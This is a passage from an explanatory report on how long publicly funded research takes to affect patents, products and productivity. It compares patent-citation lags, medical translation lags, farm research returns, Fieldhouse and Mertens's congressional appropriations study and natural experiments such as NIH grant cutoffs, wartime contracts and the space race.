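| Physics | 389 | 16% | 13.7 |
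| Chemistry | 265 | 23% | 12.4 |
| Engineering and computer science | 367 | 29% | 11.8 |

Patents cite about 4% of all papers. A 1984 paper on the elasticity of polymer composites got its first patent citation after 29 years, the longest lag in the sample. Other papers got one within a year or two, so inventors sometimes saw the value of a result long before most scientists did.

These papers are too rare to affect the overall averages much. Of about a million papers in these fields from 1992 to 1994, only 298, or roughly one in 3,400, met the conditions. The average of 13.7 years covers only papers that researchers eventually rediscovered, so it leaves out a paper that has gone unnoticed for 30 years and will become important next year.

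A government agency that reviewed its grants after ten years would have counted nearly all these papers as failures, including some that later contributed to inventions.

### Seventeen and 24 years in medicine

The best-known lags come from medicine, where people often say research takes 17 or 24 years to reach patients. The two figures cover almost entirely different parts of the process.

The 17-year figure usually comes from a calculation that Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren published in 2000. They added up the delays after a clinical study was finished, so the total excludes the time spent on the research itself. It took about a year for a journal to accept and print the study, a few months for databases to list it, and six years for it to reach reviews and textbooks. Another nine years passed before half the patients who should have received the treatment were getting it.

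British economists also arrived at 17 years when they estimated the return on research into heart disease, but they counted from the research spending to the gains in patients' health.

The 24-year figure comes from a 2008 study by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. They took 32 treatments, each reported to be effective in a very highly cited clinical study, and looked for the first paper or patent that described each one. The median lag from that first description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. The sample includes only successes, since all 32 treatments had become famous.

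The 24 years therefore end at about the point where Balas and Boren's 17 years begin, which suggests that around 40 years pass between the first description of a substance and its routine use. This total is very rough, because the two studies looked at different treatments and one figure is a median while the other is a sum of averages.

The time research takes to pay off in medicine is also a poor guide to the time it takes in computing, because a new drug needs years of trials before anyone can sell it, while a programmer can release new software the day it works.

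### What a patent citation can show

A patent's reference to a paper doesn't always mean that the paper influenced the invention, because inventors don't choose all the references. Their lawyers add some to protect the patent against later challenges, and patent examiners add others when they check whether the invention is new. Cetus cited the 1976 enzyme paper partly to argue that its own enzyme was different. That paper had come first and mattered, but a lawyer could make the same kind of argument about a paper the inventors had never read.

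Most studies that link patents to papers use the references on a patent's front page. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) compared these with the references in the main text, where inventors describe their work. Only 24% of the front-page references to academic articles also appeared in the text, and only 31% of those in the text appeared on the front page. The choice of list could therefore change which papers a study links to patents, and perhaps the lag it finds between them.

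Computing is especially hard to study this way. CERN and Tim Berners-Lee never patented the web, so there is no original patent to trace back to earlier research. Oracle's founders built a database from IBM's published papers when American law made software hard to patent. Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2025), in *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, argue that the problem is getting worse because universities increasingly produce trained models, algorithms and data sets that counts of papers and patents don't capture well.

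Companies can also learn from public research without using a paper. In *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues studied companies that supplied equipment to CERN, which often asks for things nobody has made before. The companies applied for more patents about five to eight years after their first CERN order. What they learned from CERN's engineers may have helped them even if their patents cited no CERN research.

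Even a patent with a clear link to research may never make money. In a survey described in ERA Portal Austria's *New ERC report illustrates how ERC grantees commercialise their patented inventions* (2025), grantees had put their patented inventions to commercial use in about 44% of cases. According to the European Research Council (2025), 10% to 13% of its projects report patent applications of their own. If the 44% rate also held for those projects, about 5% of all its projects would have led to a patent of their own in commercial use. Other companies may have profited from the remaining projects, but a patent citation alone can't show whether they did.

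These problems affect the number of links more than the lags. If lawyers add irrelevant papers of all ages, the average lag may not change much, but the share of patents that appear to depend on science will be too high. Unpatented software makes that share too low. The finding that 61% of patents have some connection to a paper is therefore much less reliable than the 6.7-year lag.

### The lags side by side

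The short lags in these studies generally start with the last piece of research before an invention and end with a patent or a first product. The long ones start much earlier or continue until a treatment is in wide use.

None of these lags runs from a research grant to a large industry, which is close to what Aiken and colleagues have in mind, but adding some of them together gives a rough idea. The European projects took 3.7 years on average to produce a paper. Adding Ahmadpoor and Jones's lags gives about 10 years from grant to patent application for research that inventors cite directly, and around 24 years or more for research several citation links away from a patent. A product and a large market would usually take longer still. So 20 to 30 years is plausible for research that is far from any application, but probably too long for the first payoff from research that companies can use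 directly.

| Study | Counts from | Counts to | Lag (years) | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | University paper | Citation in a company's paper | About 3 | Most frequent lag, so shorter than the average |
| Munari and colleagues | Paper | Patent application that cites it | 3.7 | Little time to observe slow cases |
| Munari and colleagues | Start of project | Patent application | 5.6 | Little time to observe slow cases |
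| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Paper that a patent cites directly | Patent application | 6.7 | Only about 10% of papers |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial use | 7.0 | No lag over 15 years could count |
| van Raan | Long-ignored paper | First patent citation | 11.8 to 13.7 | Very rare papers |
| Balas and Boren | Finished clinical study | Use for half of suitable patients | 17 | Leaves out the research itself |
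| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Paper several links from a patent | Patent application | About 20 or more | Distant links may mean little |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First description of a treatment | Famous clinical study | 24 | Only treatments that became famous |

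## National statistics on research spending and productivity

Patents and first products are weak evidence of whether research made a whole country richer, so economists compare research spending with total factor productivity. Robert Solow showed that this measure can account for much of a country's growth. According to the Cato Institute, he found that output per American worker doubled between 1909 and 1949, although capital per worker barely grew. He attributed most of the difference to better technology. His method could not show where the technology came from, so later economists have tried to estimate how much of it governments paid for, and how long beforehand.

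### Why the data fit almost any lag

In principle the method is simple. An economist takes a long record of research spending and a long record of productivity, then looks for the lag profile that makes one follow the other most closely. The trouble is that research budgets usually move slowly. Suppose a government raises its budget by exactly 3% every year. Spending from s years ago is then always the same fraction of this year's spending:

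R(t − s) = R(t) ÷ 1.03^s

If research spending grows by a steady 3% a year, spending from five years ago is always 86% of today's, and spending from 20 years ago is always 55%. Research capital stocks built with a 5-year lag and a 20-year lag will then both grow by 3% a year and match the productivity figures equally well. An economist could have a century of perfect data on such a budget and learn nothing about the lag. Only jumps and cuts in spending help to estimate it, and real budgets don't have many.

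In 1979 Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of this field, advised his colleagues to assume a plausible shape for the lag profile and not expect the data to reveal it. "Our desires have to be kept within the bounds of our means," he wrote, as quoted in *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008). Most economists followed his advice, but the shape they assume can determine their results. Studies of industrial research commonly assume that research capital loses about 15% of its value every year, starting when the money is spent. At that rate, less than half the effect is left after five years and less than a fifth after ten, so economists who assume it can't find that research takes 20 years to pay off.

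Short records also make long lags hard to measure. Testing for a 30-year lag in productivity figures that start in 1970 requires spending figures from 1940. Economists who don't have them leave out the older spending and attribute its effects to recent spending, because the two tend to rise together. Alston and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of farm research and found that those with shorter lags tended to report higher returns. Leaving out older spending can therefore make research look more profitable as well as faster to pay off.

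Even a close correlation between research spending and productivity doesn't show which caused the other, since growing countries can afford more research. Governments may also fund a field because it is about to grow quickly, in which case some of the gains would have come without the funding.

### Papers matched to industries

Because the national research budget changes slowly, some research compares industries instead. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, measured research by the number of scientific papers rather than by spending. He added up the papers published in each field over several decades, giving older ones less weight, and matched the fields to American manufacturing industries according to the scientists each industry employed. An industry with many chemists got a large stock of chemistry knowledge, while one with very few scientists got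 little from the same papers. This gave him stocks that differed across industries in the same year, when there was only one national budget.

One study found that academic papers took about 20 years to affect an industry's productivity. The lag was only about 10 years for computer science and engineering, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry indirectly, through other industries.

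The 10-year figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that computing research takes 20 to 30 years to have its greatest impact, and is much closer to the seven years Mansfield found between an academic finding and its first commercial use. But Adams's data end in the early 1980s, when computer science was still a young field and the commercial internet did not exist, so a 30-year lag in computing could hardly have shown up by then. Industries that hire many scientists also tend to do a lot of their own research, so some of the credit given to academic papers may belong to company laboratories.

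In *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production*, a review of his own research, Adams (2005) reports that the benefits of university research stay closer to their source than those that pass between companies. This is surprising, because universities publish their results and companies often keep theirs secret. He attributes it to programmes that encourage companies to work with local universities. If he is right, a country probably keeps more of the benefit of its academic research than one would expect, given that anyone can read the papers.

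### A century of farm research

Agriculture has the best records for measuring long lags. Federal and state governments spent $1.12 million on American farm research in 1889 and $4.62 billion in 2006. Alston, Pardey and two other economists compared public spending since 1890 on farm research and advice to farmers with productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002. Their spending records therefore began almost 60 years before their first productivity figures.

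They still had to assume a general shape for the lag profile, but they chose a flexible one called a gamma distribution. A simple version gives spending from s years ago a weight proportional to

(s + 1)^a × b^s

The number b is between 0 and 1. The first part makes the weight rise initially, and the second makes it fall later. Because a and b determine the whole profile, an economist only has to estimate two numbers instead of 50 separate weights. With a = 9 and b = 0.7, for example, the weight peaks at 24 years, and spending from the most recent ten years carries less than 1% of the total. Products such as drugs may need an added waiting period at the start because regulators have to approve them, according to Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013).

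In the model that Alston and his co-authors preferred, farm research had its greatest effect on productivity after 24 years. Most of the effect was over within 35 years, though some lasted for up to 50. This is the strongest statistical support for the idea that public research takes decades to pay off, but the timing depends on a technical choice. When they used the same century of data in a model that related absolute amounts instead of percentage changes, the effect peaked after 13 years instead of 24. They preferred the model with the longer lag because it fitted the data better and agreed better with what they already believed. The better fit is a good reason, but agreement with prior beliefs is a weaker one when the aim is to find out how long the lag is.

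The history of wheat gives some independent support for the longer lag. Breeders need five to ten years to develop a new variety, and the varieties in American fields in 2003 were about 12 years old on average. Together, these figures already suggest 15 to 25 years from research to an average harvest. New varieties also descend from old ones. The family tree of Pioneer 2375, which a seed company released in 1989, has 133 documented ancestors and breeding steps, nearly a quarter of them from before 1920.

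More than half of the genetic material in Pioneer 2375 came from outside the United States. Within the country, states often benefited from research that other states funded. Each dollar a state spent on farm research and advice brought an average of $21 in benefits to that state and $32 to the country as a whole, so about a third of the benefit went to other states. A crop bred for one climate and soil may do poorly in another, which limits how widely the benefits of farm research spread. Software doesn't have this limit, so the share of benefits that goes elsewhere is probably larger in computing.

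The delay is also why a return of $32 for every dollar amounts to only about 23% a year. Money growing at 23% a year takes about 17 years to grow 32-fold.

Alston and colleagues think economists should use longer lags for industrial research too. But a new crop has to grow before anyone can test it, and farmers often wait several seasons before trusting it. The 24-year figure for farming shows that long lags exist, but it is weak evidence of their length in other industries.

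### Following decisions in Congress

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, last revised December 2025) looked for jumps and cuts in funding that would reveal the lag between spending and its payoff. They collected appropriations for research and development, the amounts Congress allowed agencies to spend, for every fiscal year from 1947 to 2019. Their data cover five agencies that together account for around 90% of federal research spending: the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

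Researchers identified every year in which an agency's appropriation rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation. They found 257 such changes, about two-thirds of them increases. For each change, they read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made it.

They set aside 46 changes related to the state of the economy at the time. These included the extra money for medical research in the 2009 stimulus package, and cuts early in the Reagan administration that were meant to reduce inflation and the deficit. If research budgets rise in recessions, and productivity then recovers as it would have anyway, research will seem to have caused the recovery. The other 211 changes had other causes, such as the launch of Sputnik, President Nixon's "war on cancer" and the fear that the Soviet Union had more missiles. Decisions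 like racing the Soviets to the Moon are less likely to depend on the state of the economy.

Appropriations also provide a better starting date than spending. Agencies often spend the money years after Congress approves it, and companies can prepare in the meantime, so measuring from the date of spending might miss effects that had already begun.

The statistical method is easier than it looks. For each delay h, they estimated an equation of this form:

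y(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + controls + error

Here z(t) is the change in appropriations in quarter t, relative to the existing research capital stock, and y(t + h) is productivity h quarters later. The number γ(h) gives the effect of the change after h quarters. It was estimated for every quarter up to 15 years and plotted, which shows the delay without assuming its shape. The controls remove what could have been predicted from earlier events. They include past productivity, private research and the share prices of high-tech companies, since investors often anticipate technology booms.

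Productivity changed little for several years after a rise in civilian research appropriations. It then rose slowly, and the increase was statistically clear from about year 8 to year 15, where the analysis stops. Other measures changed earlier. The table shows the effects of an increase in appropriations large enough to raise the government's total research capital stock by 1%.

| Measure | When the increase was clear | Largest increase |
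|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Years 3 to 8 | 0.5% |
| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | Years 7 to 13 | 2% |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | From year 7 or 8 | Just over 1% |
| Total factor productivity | Years 8 to 15 | 0.2% |

It makes sense that agencies first pay for more researchers, companies then get more valuable patents, and productivity rises last. *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, Fieldhouse and Mertens's summary of an earlier draft, attributes the delay in doctorates to the time a professor needs to win a grant, recruit a student and help the student finish a degree. If productivity had risen for an unrelated reason, there would be no particular reason for the other measures to rise first.

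### What the eight years measure

The eight years in this result start with a decision in Congress. Research spending hardly changed for the first year and a half after the decision, and it peaked only after about six years. The research capital stock peaked after eight to ten years. A good part of the lag is therefore the time the government took to spend the money, so the result does not show that research itself takes eight years to pay off.

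Fieldhouse and Mertens also report that productivity and the research capital stock followed paths of roughly the same shape. That suggests a fairly short delay between spending and productivity, perhaps only a few years for the average civilian project. Some of the research could still have much longer lags, because the average includes a lot of engineering for NASA.

The results also cover only 15 years. Productivity was still about as high at the end of that period as at any point before it, so the results don't show whether the effect fades in year 16 or keeps growing until year 30. The study therefore can't test Aiken and colleagues' figure of 20 to 30 years.

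### A return of 140 to 210 percent

Only part of the 0.2% comes directly from research. After civilian research appropriations rose, state and local governments also built more schools, universities, roads and water systems. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of this construction, using other economists' estimates of how public infrastructure affects productivity. This left a productivity increase of about 0.11% for each 1% increase in the government's research capital stock. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) get 0.17% by simply plotting ten-year changes in productivity against ten-year changes in that stock, which would exaggerate the effect by about half.

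To turn this into a rate of return, they used

ρ = φ × Y ÷ K

φ is the 0.11, Y is the country's yearly output and K is the government's research capital stock. The stock is about 6% of yearly output, so ρ is 0.11 ÷ 0.06, or about 1.8. This means one more dollar of research capital raises output by about $1.80 a year. Across several versions of the calculation, the return ranges from 140% to 210%, compared with 150% to 300% in earlier drafts. The estimated share of postwar productivity growth due to government research has also been revised down, from a quarter to a fifth.

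These returns and the 23% for farm research measure different things. The 140% to 210% is the annual yield on a dollar of research capital before depreciation, which is about 16% a year. The calculation also assumes no delay between adding to the stock and getting the benefit. If the benefits of a dollar instead began eight years after the government spent it, a yield of 171%, one of Fieldhouse and Mertens's main estimates, would mean an annual return of a little over 20%, close to the farm figure. Eight years is probably too long here, since part of the measured lag comes before the spending, but the example shows that the estimated return depends heavily on the assumed delay.

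Fieldhouse and Mertens compare their result with two estimates by other economists, which put the return at 55% for private research and 67% for all research together. Private research made up 55% of the total, civilian government research 21% and defence research 24%. If civilian research returned 171% and defence research nothing, private research must have returned

(67 − 0.21 × 171) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 56%

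This is almost the same as the separate estimate for private research, but the match depends on defence research being worthless to the economy. If defence research returned as much as private research did, both figures would be about 39%.

### How far to trust it

Surprisingly, Fieldhouse and Mertens got nearly the same results when they used every change in appropriations, whatever the motive. This eases the concern about recessions and stimulus packages, but it doesn't address the possibility that Congress spends more when technology is about to advance anyway. The economist Clancy gives Sputnik as an example in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. It showed Americans that they were behind, but also that satellites worked, so money for space research had a better chance of success than usual. Controlling for share prices should account for some of this, though perhaps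 not all.

Clancy also points out that the study covers one country over about 70 years. The 74 years of quarterly data provide nearly 300 observations but fewer than five separate 15-year periods, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent observations would be.

The space race supplies some of the largest changes in the data. Without NASA, the estimated effect is about the same size, but the range of uncertainty is much wider. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the result became only marginally significant. The United States was also building its interstate highways in those years, which may have given productivity a one-time boost. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to remove the effect of infrastructure, but they acknowledge that they may have attributed some of the highways' effect to research.

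The finding that civilian research raised American productivity seems solid, since it holds under many changes of method and several other measures support it. The size of the return is much less certain.

Fieldhouse and Mertens measured American productivity after American research spending, so their results show that the United States kept at least some of the benefit of its own research. They did not try to measure what other countries gained, so their results don't show whether the United States gained more than those countries did.

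### Defence research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear long-run effect of defence research. Their estimates range from slightly negative to strongly positive, with very wide margins of error, so they do not show that the effect is zero.

They suggest several explanations: the military keeps much of its research secret, most of the extra money goes to developing particular weapons, and the benefits may take longer than 15 years to reach civilians. The history of computing makes the last explanation plausible, since a study that follows each change in spending for 15 years would miss the commercial internet, which came 26 years after the ARPANET's first connections. The department also spent very little on computer research compared with aircraft and missiles, so even a very large benefit could fail to show up in the average.

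Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied defence research by industry across rich countries and found small gains in productivity. Clancy suspects that their figures also reflect some civilian research, because countries that spend more on defence research tend to spend more on civilian research too.

### Other studies of the same history

In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) used 125 years of American data, including both world wars, and found that military spending raises output and productivity in the long run. They argue that this happens because wars and military build-ups shift government spending towards research. When they looked at increases in public research separately, productivity again rose gradually.

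This result and the weak results for defence research could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each extra dollar of defence research capital was later followed by as much as 93 cents of extra civilian research capital. A military build-up may therefore raise productivity through the civilian research that comes with it. The longer record also includes the Second World War, when the government paid for work on radar, penicillin and early computers. Fieldhouse and Mertens's analysis starts after the war, and they accept that wartime research may explain some of the fast growth of the 1950s.

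In *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2025) studied company-owned patents that the government had helped to fund. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, the team found that a public dollar invested in innovation adds roughly $8 to American output over 20 years, after discounting, and that publicly funded patents yield about twice the return of fully private ones. The benefits were greatest for work funded by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, followed by the Department of Energy and NASA, which suggests that civilian research pays off even without a space race. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own figures imply a return of about $7.40 per dollar, and the Congressional Budget Office gets $7.60.

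The closeness of these numbers is only limited evidence that they are right, because all three studies draw on much the same postwar American history, and Surico worked on two of them. Anything unusual about the United States in those decades would affect all three results.

Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) studied individual companies, which avoided the problem of having only one country to study. He used patents to identify which agencies did research relevant to each company. A maker of solar panels, for instance, would be linked mainly to the Department of Energy. According to Clancy, he found that a 1% rise in relevant government research increased a company's productivity by about 0.024% after five years. Dyèvre concludes that falling government research explains about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth, while Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at a fifth to a quarter.

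### The OECD's negative result

In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries*, which compared growth across member countries from the 1970s to the 1990s. Countries whose businesses did more research grew faster, but the estimated effect of research by governments and universities was negative. The OECD's economists wrote that, taken at face value, this would mean that public research uses up people and money that companies could have used better.

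They were cautious about this result themselves, warning that university, health and energy research may produce basic knowledge whose benefits arrive after lags too long for their method to detect. This objection is strong because, if public research takes 20 years to affect productivity, a comparison covering less than 30 years will mostly record its cost. Much public research also aims at benefits that barely show up in economic output, such as longer lives or stronger defences.

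Two other economists, Guellec and van Pottelsberghe, found the opposite in a study the OECD published in 2001. They compared 16 member countries from 1980 to 1998 and found that 1% more public research went with 0.17% higher productivity. But their period was short too, so it would be unfair to dismiss the negative result for that reason and accept the positive one. The two studies mostly show how much such comparisons depend on the method.

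The OECD's negative result could also arise because countries use each other's research. If every country could use every other country's results equally well, public research would make all of them grow faster but give the biggest spenders no lead, so a comparison between countries would find no effect. The OECD's result is therefore compatible with large benefits from public research, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that a country's research budget predicts how well that country will do.

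### Kealey's case against public funding

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, has cited the OECD's finding to support his broader argument that economies don't need governments to fund science, which he made in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996). Britain led the Industrial Revolution while its government spent little on research and the French state spent much more. The United States became the world's richest large economy before 1940, when federal support for science was still small, and its long-run growth did not speed up after that support increased.

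Kealey also disputes the theory that companies will invest too little in research because others can copy their results. He argues that copying is expensive because a company has to do its own research to keep up with other people's, as Rosenberg thought. In his view, public money mostly replaces private spending on research.

The history gives his argument only limited support. American governments were already paying for farm research in the 1880s, when farming was a much larger part of the economy. The United States also drew heavily on European science in those years, as Bush pointed out, and some of that science had public funding. This is good reason to think that a country can grow rich on other countries' research, but it is weak evidence that the world could do without public research.

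Steady growth doesn't prove much either, because growth might have slowed without the research. Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures suggest that productivity growth did slow when public research grew more slowly. American productivity grew by 1.98% a year from 1947 to 1969, and they attribute about 0.48 points of that to civilian government research. From 1970 to 1989 it grew by 0.98% a year, with 0.25 points attributed to research. If those estimates are roughly right, weaker growth in public research explains nearly a quarter of the slowdown.

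David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of studies on whether public research money replaces private money and found conflicting answers. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, private research capital rose after an increase in civilian research, by up to 20 cents for each federal dollar. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what Kealey predicts.

He has a stronger point about what companies would do if governments stopped funding research. The studies all measure the effect of modest changes in the amount of public research in a country that always had a lot of it, so they can't show what American companies would have built up over 80 years without any. Companies would probably have done more research than they do now. But only about 6 cents of each private research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 34 cents of each federal civilian research dollar, so companies would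 have had to change their spending a great deal to fill the gap.

Salter and Martin (2001) reviewed the earlier literature in *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* and concluded that statistical studies have real limitations but point to very substantial benefits. Newer work has mostly strengthened that conclusion for the United States.

### Basic research is only part of the total

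Most of these studies measure all public research, not only basic research. The farm figures include practical advice to farmers, and NASA's budget includes building rockets. When a rise in civilian appropriations added a dollar to yearly research spending at its peak, at most 32 cents of the increase went to basic research.

Adams comes closest to measuring basic research separately, because he counted academic papers. He found a lag of about 20 years for science, much longer than the eight years in the study of appropriations. Some of that gap probably reflects the difference between basic research and other kinds of research. The two studies also measure from different starting points. Adams measured from publication, which usually comes years after the funding, so his lag would be even longer if measured from the grant.

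Basic research may account for more than its share of the benefit. It makes up a larger part of civilian research than of defence research, and only civilian research shows clear gains. After an increase in civilian appropriations, spending on basic research also stayed high while spending on development fell back. But civilian and defence research also differ in secrecy and purpose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of basic research. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that future work could separate research by type or by agency. The National Science Foundation would be the natural agency to study, since it mainly funds basic research at universities, but its budget has always been small compared with NASA's at the height of the space race, so its effect on national productivity would be hard to see.

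## Natural experiments with research money

National statistics can't show what American productivity would have been if Congress had spent less on research. Some economists therefore look within a country for fields, places or companies that got extra research money for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and compare them with similar ones that got less. They call this a natural experiment because a political or bureaucratic accident takes the place of random assignment.

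Suppose two towns each produce 100 patents a year. Town A gets a government laboratory because an influential senator lives there. Ten years later A produces 150 patents a year and B produces 120. The estimated effect of the laboratory is

(150 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 30 patents a year

Town B's growth estimates how much A would have grown without the money. A national recession or boom would affect both towns and drop out of the calculation. The estimate would be wrong if the government had picked A because it was already about to grow, so economists put most of their effort into ruling that out.

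This is better evidence of cause than a national series, and it provides hundreds or thousands of comparisons. But it usually covers a shorter period. After 20 years, town B may have its own laboratory and town A's best inventors may have moved away, so nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is due to the original decision.

### Medical grants near the cutoff

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a quirk in how the National Institutes of Health award grants. Committees of scientists, each covering a scientific topic, score and rank applications. Separate institutes, most covering a group of diseases, then fund applications in order of rank until their money runs out.

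An application's rank depends partly on the other applications its committee receives. A cancer project may rank badly because it is up against several excellent diabetes projects, while an equally good cancer project ranks well in another committee. Near the funding cutoff, this can decide which field gets the money.

Azoulay and colleagues give a made-up example in which the cancer institute has five applications close to the cutoff from cell signalling and five from tumour physiology, each for $2 million. If chance alone decided, half of each field's applications would succeed on average, and each field would receive $5 million. In the example, two cell signalling applications and three tumour physiology applications succeed, so cell signalling gets $4 million and tumour physiology gets $6 million, which includes a windfall of $1 million.

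They calculated such windfalls for real grants from 1980 to 2005, using the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff, and counted related company patents up to 2012. A field's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, as one would expect if the windfalls were luck.

An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to 5.3. Simpler comparisons, which used all the changes in a field's funding, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2 to 3.6 patents, but they do less to rule out that money went where progress was likely anyway. Roughly half or more of the extra patents were mainly for diseases outside the area whose budget paid for the research. Earlier studies that matched cancer grants only to cancer treatments would have missed these.

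Few of the patents were for medicines that reached patients. After 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced a paper cited in a patent on an approved drug. From these rare cases, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million in grants leads to about $23 million in drug sales. That figure is rough, and it doesn't subtract what companies spend on developing and making the drugs.

The method allows for long delays, because a patent from 2005 can count towards a grant from 1985. Only about 20% of grants from the early 1980s produced research that a patent cited within ten years. By 2012, patents had cited research from 43% of all the grants in the study. But the newest grants had only seven years to show results, and the figure of 2.7 patents is a total for the time available, so it doesn't show when the benefits came.

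### Wartime research contracts

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) is the study with the clearest long-run effects. It uses records of all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, Vannevar Bush's wartime agency, to see which places and technologies got the most support and what happened to them afterwards.

The armed forces needed radar and similar technologies urgently, so Bush's office had little reason to consider which American towns would have thriving industries in 1970. Its spending is therefore a reasonable natural experiment. It is an imperfect one because the office gave contracts to laboratories that could do the work quickly, and some of those would probably have done well after the war anyway. The comparison therefore depends on how similar the places were before the funding.

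Gross and Sampat found that the contracts started clusters of technology companies across the country, bringing more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, which they attribute mainly to the clusters, because a town's skilled engineers and specialised suppliers attract other companies. The war also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

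About 30 years of higher activity is good evidence that research money can have very long-lasting effects, but weaker evidence that those effects take a long time to begin. A town that pulls ahead in 1950 and is still ahead in 1975 has benefited for 25 years, but the benefit began soon after the research. The money also paid for applied research, and a cluster that began with military engineering may not be a good guide to how long basic science takes to pay off.

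### The space race

NASA's budget peaked at 4.4% of federal spending in 1966, and more than 400,000 people worked on its projects at the height of the space race. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) examines how this spending affected American manufacturing.

NASA wanted the best suppliers it could find, and those companies might have grown without its money. To address this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space programme needs. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already worked on them. An industry that happened to have the right skills before the space race was likely to get NASA money later. They compared industries in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

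Output, jobs and capital grew 35% to 50% more in these industries than in others. But in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview, Whalley said there was little sign that the industries became more productive, and Kantor said the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, puts the figure for ordinary government spending at 60 to 80 cents.

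That figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* put it at $1.60 per dollar, within the range other economists had found for government spending in general. Both versions still led to the conclusion that space money did no more for the economy than other public money.

Long delays probably don't explain the weak result. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s, even though companies had by then had at least 20 years to use what NASA's contractors had learned. Kantor's explanation is that engineers reached the Moon mostly by combining and speeding up existing ideas, and produced little new knowledge. Universities employed only 1.7% of the people working for NASA and its contractors in 1965. The result is therefore a reason not to count all research spending as an investment in future technology,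 but it provides little evidence about basic research.

This result is harder to reconcile with the national results of Fieldhouse and Mertens, in which the space race provided some of the largest increases in funding. The benefits may have spread too widely for Kantor and Whalley to detect. If Apollo's demand for early integrated circuits made electronics cheaper everywhere, for example, it would have helped every county, and a comparison between counties would miss the benefit. According to the 2023 draft, the data also leave out services, foreign companies, universities and NASA's own research centres.

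### Studies of companies

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied US Energy Department grants to small companies. Some states add their own money to these grants, so similar companies that win the same federal grant can receive different totals depending on where they are. For every additional patent the grant recipients produced, other inventors who benefited from their work produced about three more, so counting only the recipients' patents would miss most of the effect.

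Dyèvre's study of individual companies uses changes in what government agencies work on, which expose some companies to more relevant research than others. It has just over 7,000 observations, each covering one company in one period.

His main estimate, a 0.024% rise in productivity after five years for each 1% of extra government research, sounds tiny. In *May 2025 Updates*, Clancy (2025) offers a way to judge it. Government pays for about 45% of American research, so raising the country's total by 1% through public money alone would take a 2.2% increase in government research. That would raise productivity by

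2.2 × 0.024% ≈ 0.053%

Income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since the 1950s. If research caused all of that growth, 1% more research might add 0.018%. Dyèvre's figure is about three times as large, which Clancy takes as a sign that public research has above-average returns.

The comparison probably overstates the benefits of public research. Dyèvre needs patents to identify relevant research, so his sample consists of companies that invent things. These companies can use new science more easily than restaurants or hairdressers, which also contribute to national income. Governments may also move money towards technologies that are already improving fast.

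### Which studies could see a delay of decades

| Study | Why some got more money | Main result | Years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Luck near the cutoff for medical grants | 2.7 more company patents per $10 million | 7 to 32 |
| Gross and Sampat | Military needs in the Second World War | Lasting clusters of technology companies | About 30 |
| Kantor and Whalley | Skills that matched the needs of a space programme | 35% to 50% local growth, little productivity gain | About 30 |
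| Myers and Lanahan | State top-ups to federal energy grants | Three patents by others for each one by a recipient | Too few for lags of decades |
| Dyèvre | Changes in what agencies research | 0.024% higher productivity for 1% more research | 5 |

The two studies with about 30 years of follow-up for all their subjects cover wartime projects and spacecraft, which are far from basic research. The medical study comes closest to basic research, since only about a third of the institutes' money goes to clinical work, but it measures no outcomes beyond patents and drug sales.

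None of the five studies directly tests whether basic research has its greatest effect after 20 to 30 years. Dyèvre's estimate shows that companies can gain from public research within five years, but not whether most of the benefit comes by then or later.

### Does public money replace private research?

Crowding out happens when public research money reduces private research. A company might accept a grant for a project it would have paid for anyway. It might also drop a project because public research has made it easier for competitors to enter the market. Crowding in happens when public research turns up something promising and companies spend more to develop it.

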